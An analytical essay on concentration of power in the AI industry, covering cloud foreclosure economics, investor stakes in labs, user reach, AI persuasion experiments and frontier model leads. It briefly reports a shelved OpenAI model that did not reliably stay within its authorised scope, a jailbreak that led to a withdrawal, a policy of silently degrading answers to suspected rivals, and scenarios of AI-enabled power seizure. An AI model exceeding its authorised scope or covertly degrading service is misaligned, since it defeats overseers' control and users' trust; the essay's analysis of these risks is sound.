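Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or offering it on worse terms. Suppose a company called Tarnfield owns a cloud, sells its own AI model, and rents computing power to a rival lab called Pell. The computing power needed to serve one customer costs Tarnfield $1.00, and it charges Pell $1.50 for the same amount. Both companies sell their AI service for $2.00 per customer and have no other costs.

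Tarnfield makes a profit of $0.50 on each of Pell's customers. If it cuts Pell off, it loses that $0.50 but makes $1.00 on every customer who switches to its own model. With 100 customers, it loses $50, so more than 50 must switch for the cutoff to increase its profit. In general, the share of customers who switch must exceed the profit lost per customer divided by the profit gained on each one who switches. Small changes to the arrangement can change the answer considerably.

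| Situation | Lost per Pell customer | Gained per customer who moves | Share who must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $0.50 | $1.00 | More than 50% |
| Tarnfield owns 14.7% of Pell | $0.57 | $1.00 | More than 57% |
| Tarnfield takes 20% of Pell's revenue | $0.90 | $1.00 | More than 90% |
| Without Pell, Tarnfield can charge $2.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 | More than 33% |
| Somebody else will rent the compute for $1.50 | Nothing | $0.50 extra | Any |

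A stake in the lab makes a cut-off less attractive, because Tarnfield would be destroying some of its own investment. A share of the lab's revenue discourages a cut-off much more. A chip shortage makes a cut-off more attractive. If other customers are queuing for the chips, Tarnfield loses no rental income by dropping Pell, and every customer it wins is a gain. In late 2023, according to the FTC study, developers reported waiting months for AI chips at the major clouds, and one cloud company admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups.

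A stake in one lab can also give the owner a reason to harm another. Suppose that Tarnfield has no good model of its own and that a second lab, Quill, rents from it on the same terms as Pell. If Tarnfield cut off Quill and all of Quill's customers went to Pell, Tarnfield would earn the same $0.50 rent on each customer as before. But if it owned 14.7% of Pell, it would earn about $0.57 on each customer who moved, so cutting off Quill would be profitable if more than about 87% of Quill's customers moved. FTC staff flagged the possibility that a cloud company might limit computing power for labs other than its partner.

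Tarnfield would probably do better to raise Pell's rent than to cut it off. At a rent of $1.80, Tarnfield would earn $0.80 on each customer who stayed with Pell and $1.00 on each who switched to Tarnfield. Pell's margin would fall from $0.50 to $0.20, leaving it less to spend on its next model. Delivering new chips to Pell more slowly would have a similar effect. Outsiders would find such steps hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining, so the absence of a dramatic cut-off is only weak evidence that suppliers treat labs fairly.

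All these calculations assume that Pell cannot move to another cloud. If it can move without interrupting its service, it will keep almost all its customers, and Tarnfield will lose Pell's rent and gain little.

### What a supplier learns about its customer

A cloud company needs to know how many chips a lab will want and when, but the partnerships in the FTC study involved sharing much more than that. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and one called its partnership a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and a participant described such employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

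Some of this information could help a supplier compete with its customer. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Staff also found a document in which one participant discussed the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

Cloud companies also get information about labs outside their partnerships. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run services through which customers can choose among many developers' models, including the cloud company's own. This gives them sales data on competing models that an outside lab doesn't have, and they can use it to build something similar to the models that sell.

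Staff based these findings on documents submitted up to September 2024, withheld many details to protect business secrets, and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. They described effects on competition as things to watch. Lina Khan, then FTC chair, was less cautious. She said in the agency's press release that the report showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two commissioners supported only part of the report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, emphasised AI's promise for innovation and economic growth.

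A supplier's knowledge may also provide a safeguard. If a lab's leader wanted to run a huge AI workforce in secret, as in the scenarios of sudden seizure, the cloud company would see how much computing power the lab was using, though perhaps not for what. It could then ask questions or stop the service. Google DeepMind has no outside supplier for most of its computing power. Depending on a supplier makes a lab weaker against incumbents, but it may also make the lab safer for everybody else, provided that the supplier is paying attention and isn't part of the plan.

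### Stakes, loans and contracts

The cloud companies now own large parts of the two leading labs. The Anthropic figures, from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, are the stakes Amazon and Google would hold after the stock-market listing planned for November 2026. The figure for Microsoft's stake dates from March 2026 and comes from a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson that Advisor Perspectives republished.

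| Investor and lab | Stake | Votes and board | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27% | Gave up its board observer seat in 2024 | Access to OpenAI's technology and 20% of its revenue (2025 terms) |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converted all its notes | No votes, board seat or observer | At least $110 billion of cloud spending by Anthropic up to April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% | No votes | Can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets |

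The account of Microsoft's other rights comes from the AI Now Institute and may be out of date, because the two companies have revised their agreement more than once. Rijo and NDTV Profit both reported that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, but the amended filing puts it at 14.7%, perhaps because the cap counts shares differently. Either way, the notes give Amazon a larger financial interest than its current shareholding suggests.

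The contracts probably constrain Anthropic more than the shares do. Anthropic must pay Amazon the full $110 billion however much of the computing power it uses, and it can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching targets for computing capacity. If Anthropic misses Google's revenue targets, it could lose funding at a worse time, since a lab with less revenue than expected is likely to need the money more.

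In these deals, a cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. FTC staff called this circular spending. It makes the investment less risky for the cloud company. One cloud company noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself.

Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's Colossus data centre could be worth up to $45 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, an investment company's blog. Anthropic can therefore leave if it finds a better price, but SpaceX can also end the contract and give Anthropic, its competitor, only three months to move an enormous amount of work elsewhere.

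Anthropic also relies on cloud companies for customers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through them, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company could favour its own model by making Claude harder to find or buy, without restricting Anthropic's computing power.

### Have investors changed what a lab does?

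Contracts with cloud providers have certainly restricted AI labs. According to the FTC study, at least one lab could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or give its own customers a substantially better version. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. These terms limited where and when the labs could offer their models, but not what the models could do.

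Cases where an investor used its shares to overrule a lab are much harder to find. The study found that one cloud company had a right to be consulted and that at least one received advance notice of important decisions. But staff noted that the companies had used such rights to different extents, and that some rights could affect daily operations more than others. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that Microsoft could block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. A veto like that gives an investor bargaining power even if the investor never uses it.

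The clearest example of influence without votes came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. The offer was credible because Microsoft had the computing power and the rights to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared: "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything". The board reinstated Altman within days. Microsoft was not the only reason, since most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, but its offer gave them somewhere to go.

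Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence to the contrary. The company refused to drop its conditions against using Claude for autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. Olson, in the column that Advisor Perspectives republished, argued that large technology companies' money had not yet given them influence over how Anthropic operates, and that its commercial success gave its refusal weight. The dispute shows that a lab funded by large technology companies can defy a powerful customer, but not that it can defy those investors, because nothing in her account suggests that Amazon or Google had asked Anthropic to give in.

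### What the labs have on their side

OpenAI and Anthropic have both become less dependent on any single supplier. OpenAI once used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider but now also gets computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic can spread its work over four families of chips, and Epoch reported that the lab planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, which would give it some hardware of its own. OpenAI's Jalapeño processor is a step in the same direction. Neither lab is self-sufficient, though, because a new chip still needs a factory to make it and a data centre to house it.

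Switching suppliers also takes time. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Amazon's, or vice versa, so a lab has to rewrite part of its code to move between them. A lab that already runs its models on several kinds of chip has done much of this work, but it still needs the new supplier to have enough free capacity, so a shortage weakens it too.

The suppliers would suffer if a large lab failed, though much less than the lab. At the proposed share price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would be worth $135 billion to $150 billion, or about 5% of Amazon's market value, according to Asianet Newsable. Google's stake would be worth up to 4% of Alphabet's market value. Amazon has also built its Rainier data centres for Anthropic's models and would have to find other customers for them if Anthropic failed. These losses would hurt Amazon's shareholders, but its shops and the rest of its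 cloud business would keep running, while Anthropic might not survive losing Amazon.

The Tarnfield example suggests that Anthropic should worry more about Alphabet than about Amazon. Amazon's own models were weak in mid-2025. If they still are, few of Claude's customers would switch to them if Amazon cut Anthropic off, and Amazon would lose its rent and damage its investment for little in return. Alphabet has more to gain, because Gemini is a serious alternative to Claude. A 13.7% stake in Anthropic would be a weak deterrent, since it raises the share of customers who would have to switch for a cut-off to be worthwhile only from 50% to about 57%. Anthropic's better protection against Alphabet is that Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX also want its business. That protection would weaken if they ran short of chips, or if they came to prefer selling their own models to renting out their data centres.

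## How much influence comes from reaching billions of users?

Alphabet and Meta can put a new AI product in front of billions of people who already use their search page, phones and apps. OpenAI had no such audience when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it now has more than a billion users. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

### Comparing the numbers

The companies supplied all the figures in this table, and they count users over different periods.

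| Product | Users | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's apps together | 3.64 billion | Daily | September 2026 |
| Instagram alone | 3 billion | Monthly | October 2025 |
| Meta AI | Over 1 billion | Monthly | October 2025 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | Monthly | August 2026 |
| Windows | Over 1 billion devices | Monthly | 2025 |
| Microsoft's Copilot assistants | 150 million | Monthly | October 2025 |
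| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly | December 2026 |
| Claude | About 40 million customers | Not given | November 2026 |

Meta (2026) published the figure for its apps with its third-quarter results. The figures for Instagram and the Meta AI assistant come from BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement*, the Gemini figure from TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, and the ChatGPT and Claude figures from Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Microsoft announced its own figures in 2025. Those figures may be out of date, as may the Instagram and Meta AI figures, which are also from 2025.

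One product's monthly users can't be compared with another's weekly users to work out how many times larger one audience is, because the gap between monthly and weekly counts depends on how often people use a product. If 3,000 people each open an app once a month, spread evenly over the days, it has 3,000 monthly users, about 700 weekly users and 100 daily users. If the same people opened it every day, all three counts would be 3,000.

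User counts for different periods can still show which product is ahead, because a product's monthly count is never lower than its weekly count, which is never lower than its daily count. ChatGPT must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, more than the Gemini app, though nobody outside Google can tell how many more. Meta's apps must have at least 3.64 billion weekly users, about three times as many as ChatGPT.

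Search has no row in the table because Google reports growth in searches rather than a number of people. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said people ask ChatGPT search-like questions at about 20% of Google's search volume, according to 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). This would be the best like-for-like comparison available, but it is a competitor's estimate relayed in a machine-written news summary.

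Claude's figure is the hardest to interpret because Anthropic did not separate consumers from businesses, and one business customer may have thousands of employees who use Claude. About 11,900 large customers brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic therefore has far more reach into the work of large companies than into the private lives of voters.

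### How reach becomes influence

A default is the option people get if they don't choose one. Google paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers, according to evidence in the US government's monopoly case against it. Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of defaults in a field experiment, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). When they made people choose a search engine, the market share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only about one percentage point. But when they paid Google users to switch their default to Bing for two weeks, many kept Bing after the payments ended. Most people don't seem to care much which engine they have, and they rarely reconsider. A company that chooses the default AI assistant on new phones could keep many users in the same way.

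Bundling means adding an assistant to a product people already use. Google is merging its AI answers and its chatbot-style AI Mode with ordinary search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, so people will encounter its AI without choosing to. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said people use Meta AI most on WhatsApp, as TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reported. But bundling doesn't guarantee success. Microsoft put Copilot into Windows and Office, yet in October 2025 its assistants had about a fifth as many monthly users as ChatGPT had weekly users.

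A company that ranks information decides what people see first. Meta claimed in 2025 that better AI recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, its rival to X. It also said in 2026 that its advertising models and its AI-based understanding of users had contributed to an 8.3% rise in clicks on Facebook ads. These are Meta's claims about its own products, but they are plausible. They show that ranking changes what people do, but are much weaker evidence that it changes what people believe.

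Personal data makes ranking and advice more effective. Meta says AI will give it "a first-principles understanding of what you care about", according to Radio Generation's *Meta reports 3.5 billion daily users as AI push gathers pace*. OpenAI is collecting similar knowledge through personal agents called dots, which monitor a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites and, for some American subscribers, pay for purchases the user confirms. A company with that much access would know about a user's debts and doctor's appointments as well as their opinions.

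An assistant also gives advice in private. Rivals can see a newspaper's slanted front page and complain, but if an assistant slightly favours one candidate when undecided voters ask about schools, each voter sees only their own conversation. Outside researchers can put the same questions to the model, but they can't easily reproduce answers that depend on a user's personal history.

### How persuasive is AI in conversation?

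The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions first posted in June 2026 and have since updated. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

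The researchers tried hard to help the human persuaders compete. They offered prizes of up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the topics, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The debaters included four world champions. Before a second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
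|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted participants' views by about 13 points on average. Of those who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

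The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were very poor at telling which persuaders had made things up, so users couldn't be relied on to notice if a company allowed its model to mislead them.

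The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The gap is large, but donating a few pence is very different from voting.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

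The experiments don't show that a company could steer a whole population. The researchers told the models to persuade, and paid participants spent a median of 14 minutes with them. Ordinary users choose their own topics, can leave, and also hear from friends, newspapers and rival assistants. Suppose 30% of an electorate uses one assistant and a tenth of those users have one long conversation with it about a particular policy. If the experimental effects held, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.4 points at first and by less than 0.1 points some months later. To shift opinion much further, a company would need many more conversations or a way to make the effects accumulate. Nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate over repeated conversations.

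Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure often matters more than persuasiveness, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to convince them. This favours companies with a large audience. But a company with a larger audience doesn't necessarily have a more persuasive model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the experiments on political opinions, although Anthropic has by far the smallest known audience of the companies in the table of users.

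### Do feeds and assistants change political views in ordinary use?

The largest experiments on feeds found little effect on users' political attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users, chosen at random, with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, including more political posts, but their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge did not measurably change.

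A later experiment on X complicates this result. Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues, though not in their party loyalty, while users who moved the other way did not change. One explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. If so, the Meta experiment may have missed an effect because three months without ranking couldn't undo its participants' years of using ranked feeds.

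Neither experiment tested an owner who was trying to change opinions. Both also altered the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they couldn't measure what happens when newspapers and politicians change what they write to suit an algorithm. Still, the null result makes it hard to believe that ordinary ranking has a large and quick effect on most people's views.

For assistants, most of the evidence comes from single conversations that researchers arranged. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues asked 935 registered American voters to discuss the presidential candidates with AI models that had no instruction to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, so an assistant may influence somebody's vote without being instructed to. However, Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that conversational AI increased people's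 political knowledge about as much as their own internet searches did.

A trusted assistant probably influences people more per conversation than a feed or a search page does, if the company wants it to. A shift of 13 points after 14 minutes is much larger than anything the feed experiments found. But that comparison is between a model used to persuade and a feed designed mostly to hold attention, and it doesn't account for how often people use each one. Somebody who looks at Instagram every day may ask an assistant about politics only a few times a year, so the assistant may not have more influence per user.

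It is also unproven that users' trust in an assistant makes it more persuasive. The persuaders in the Hackenburg study were strangers to the people they addressed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and an assistant that has managed someone's calendar for two years may benefit in the same way. But it may lose that person's trust quickly if a journalist shows that it has been promoting its maker's interests.

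### Is an incumbent's reach harder to copy?

OpenAI shows that a newcomer can match an incumbent's reach. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reported that ChatGPT took three years to reach a billion monthly app users, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took between five and eight.

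But OpenAI is the only lab that has managed this. Perplexity, an AI search company, had just over 100 million monthly users in April 2026. OpenAI was also early, an advantage a new competitor can't have.

Incumbents have since built audiences like OpenAI's. The Gemini app had 350 million monthly users in March 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025), and reached a billion about 17 months later. ChatGPT's weekly audience roughly doubled over the same period, so Gemini grew faster, though from a lower base. Google's search page and Android phones must have helped, but Microsoft's experience with Copilot suggests they wouldn't have been enough without a product people liked.

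An incumbent's control of the places where people start, such as the phone, the browser and the messaging app, is therefore the hardest part of its reach to copy. OpenAI reaches much of its huge audience through devices and app stores that Apple and Google control. Its dots also need access to email and calendars that belong to Google, Microsoft and Apple. These companies could slow or restrict that access and give their own assistants better terms. This would also be foreclosure, but of a route to customers instead of computing power. OpenAI has some protection because customers would notice if ChatGPT suddenly stopped reading their email, but they might not notice if Gemini worked a little better.

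### Why reach matters more for entrenchment

Having a billion ordinary users is of limited help in a sudden seizure of power, because a popular product doesn't give a plotter a secret lead in AI or place AI systems inside an army. The main exception is the first few hours of a coup, when plotters could use a feed or an assistant to spread their message, as they once used radio stations, and it wouldn't matter if the effect wore off within months.

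When entrenchment is gradual, small effects have time to add up. A default that keeps a few extra users each year, or an assistant that repeats the same slant in thousands of conversations, may matter more over a decade than in any one election. Users can also become dependent without being persuaded of anything. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found in the company's own data that the longer people have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the more kinds of task they use it for. Someone whose assistant holds their passwords and runs their errands would find it inconvenient to leave, even if they had come to distrust the company.

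A large audience can also make a government reluctant to act, since voters may blame it for taking away something they use every day, but this protection has limits. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to telephone Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell it. Calls flooded representatives' offices, but the House passed the bill within a week by 352 votes to 65. Despite TikTok's reach and devoted users, American lawmakers could imagine doing without it. They would find it harder to do without a company if their own staff, hospitals and tax offices relied on its assistant.

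## How close is each kind of company to the frontier, and what is a lead worth?

To seize power suddenly, a company would have to lead the frontier for long enough to act. Specialised labs have led most of the time since 2023, but no single model stays ahead for long. Google took first place on a well-known ranking in October 2026.

### Who has led since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives the longest consistent record of model capabilities. Epoch AI combines results from many tests, known as benchmarks, into one score per model. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's result from its overall score. Harder benchmarks still separate models that get nearly everything right on older ones, so Epoch can compare models released years apart. The points have no natural unit, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150,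 so 20 points represent about 14 months of progress in that period.

In Epoch AI's scores, using data from 1 September 2026, 18 models from GPT-4 onward set a record when they came out. This counts only the best model when several came out on the same day. OpenAI made 13 of the 18, Anthropic three and Google two. Five of OpenAI's 13 are "Pro" versions of its other models, which inflates its total. Counting every variant that beat the previous record would raise OpenAI's total to 18 and leave the other two companies' totals unchanged.

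The time each company spent in the lead is a better measure because it excludes occasions when a company beat its own record. The table shows this time, calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Company that took the lead | Model | Date | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 72 |
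| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 84, and still in front on 1 September |

OpenAI was in front for about 80% of the period, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. Some changes of leader are uncertain because the scores have wide margins of error. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, but each score could be off by about three. In another edition of Epoch AI's data, Fable 5 is slightly behind, so OpenAI would still have had the lead.

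Individual models don't stay at the top for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, which found a median time at the top of about seven weeks from February 2024 to mid-2026. But this counts a new OpenAI model replacing an older one as a change of leader. A company's lead matters more for its power than a model's, and OpenAI has led for three periods of roughly six to seven months since September 2024.

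The other companies were several months behind in the September data. Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came out in August 2026 with a score that OpenAI had passed five months earlier. The best models from Meta and xAI were about six months behind. The data included no Amazon or Microsoft models newer than December 2024, which fits the view that these two companies have mostly relied on other companies' models.

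Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, which would make eight points nearly seven months, but either delay is short. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

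### Google's return

Google improved its position quickly in the autumn of 2026. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index of model performance, ranked Anthropic first among developers, OpenAI second, Meta third and Google seventh. At the end of the month Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 and tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model of that class had scored 30.

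Google took first place four weeks later with Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon scored 59 on a new version of the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Meta's best model was nine points behind Carbon.

Both labs responded in November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a coding benchmark, compared with 61.2% for Carbon, but that Carbon stayed ahead on a test of business workflows. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed it led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that Fable's score covered only 113 of the test's 122 tasks.

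These results don't establish a single leader. Companies choose which results to publish, and scores can depend heavily on the software used to run a model during a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with software that rival developers couldn't use, but 62.7% with neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Rankings also differ. Epoch's August scores put Google slightly ahead of Meta, while Artificial Analysis put Meta four places ahead of Google a few weeks later.

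The results show that one diversified incumbent, Alphabet, can build models as good as the labs' best. Focused labs have still been first far more often, but that comparison covers only two labs and Alphabet, so it is weak evidence about incumbents in general.

### How much capability does a lead buy?

A lead in months becomes easier to interpret when converted into the length of task a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes successfully half of the time. METR defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

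2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

The website Globaia gives a doubling time of four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 89 days since 2024.

| Lead | If horizons double every four months | If they double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| Seven months | 3.4 times | 5.3 times |
| One year | 8 times | 17 times |

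With a three-month lead, a company's model could therefore do tasks of 17 to 20 hours when its rival's could do tasks of 10 hours. This calculation assumes that both companies improve at the same steady pace. The horizon is also a limited measure, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and succeeding half of the time isn't good enough for running a pension system or commanding a drone.

Neither factor measures political power, which also depends on what a company can get other people to accept and whether they can stop it. A company whose AI can work twice as long without help doesn't thereby gain twice as much influence over lawmakers or generals. A seven-week lead would be far too short to place AI systems throughout an army, whatever the model could do.

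But a small lead could matter greatly if it crossed an important threshold. Suppose one company's model can find a flaw in a government's computer systems and its rival's model narrowly fails to. Even if the better model's time horizon is only 1.3 times as long, the government has no defence until somebody finds and repairs the flaw. A much larger lead, such as a time horizon five times as long, might give a company no political advantage if its model was better only at designing spreadsheets.

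Software security shows how such a threshold might work. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. It gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing before releasing it publicly, so that they could repair their systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them. A model owner who kept the flaws secret could have used the same few months to break into other people's systems.

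### What public rankings miss

Public rankings compare only the models that companies release or submit for testing. Epoch's September data, for example, has no score for Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. The index therefore ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first in late April and May without comparing it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had.

Rankings also leave out models that developers are still using only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a METR report on a more advanced internal model that Anthropic had at about the time it released Mythos 5.2. METR had also tested an early version of the Mythos 5.2 generation that was better at AI research than the version customers got.

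Using models internally before release makes public rankings understate a lead only when the leader waits longer than its rivals. If every company holds its models back for three months, the gaps between release dates still show who is ahead and by how much. But suppose a lab appears to be seven weeks ahead and holds its models back for three months longer than everyone else. Its actual lead is nearly five months, and with horizons doubling every four months, it can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as its rivals can, rather than 1.3 times.

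Both kinds of company restrict access to some models. Google first offered Argon to selected users, then released it more widely about two weeks later through products including the Gemini app and Search, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reported that Carbon went first to selected cybersecurity companies. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards, while approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Outsiders can sometimes evaluate a restricted model, as Artificial Analysis did when it rated Argon before the public could use it.

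There are good safety reasons for these restrictions, since a model that can repair software flaws can also exploit them. Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the restrictions nevertheless create a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when users seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski wants a publicly supported research programme with its own computing power, though he accepts that it couldn't match the largest labs' budgets. Such a programme would give outsiders a better idea of what frontier models can do, but they still wouldn't know what a company was keeping to itself.

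A company may also shelve a model altogether. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can't tell how far ahead of its rivals that model was, but it would have been poorly suited to seizing power, which requires AI that follows instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report, so any advantage from having sole access to the shelved model may also have been brief.

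A government can also take a leading model off the market. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak (a way around its safeguards). For a time, the public couldn't use the model with the highest score on Epoch's list. Anthropic lost sales and users during that time, but withdrawing a model from sale doesn't by itself stop a company from using it internally.

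### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

A short lead would matter much more if AI systems sped up AI research, because the company ahead could then widen it.

Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

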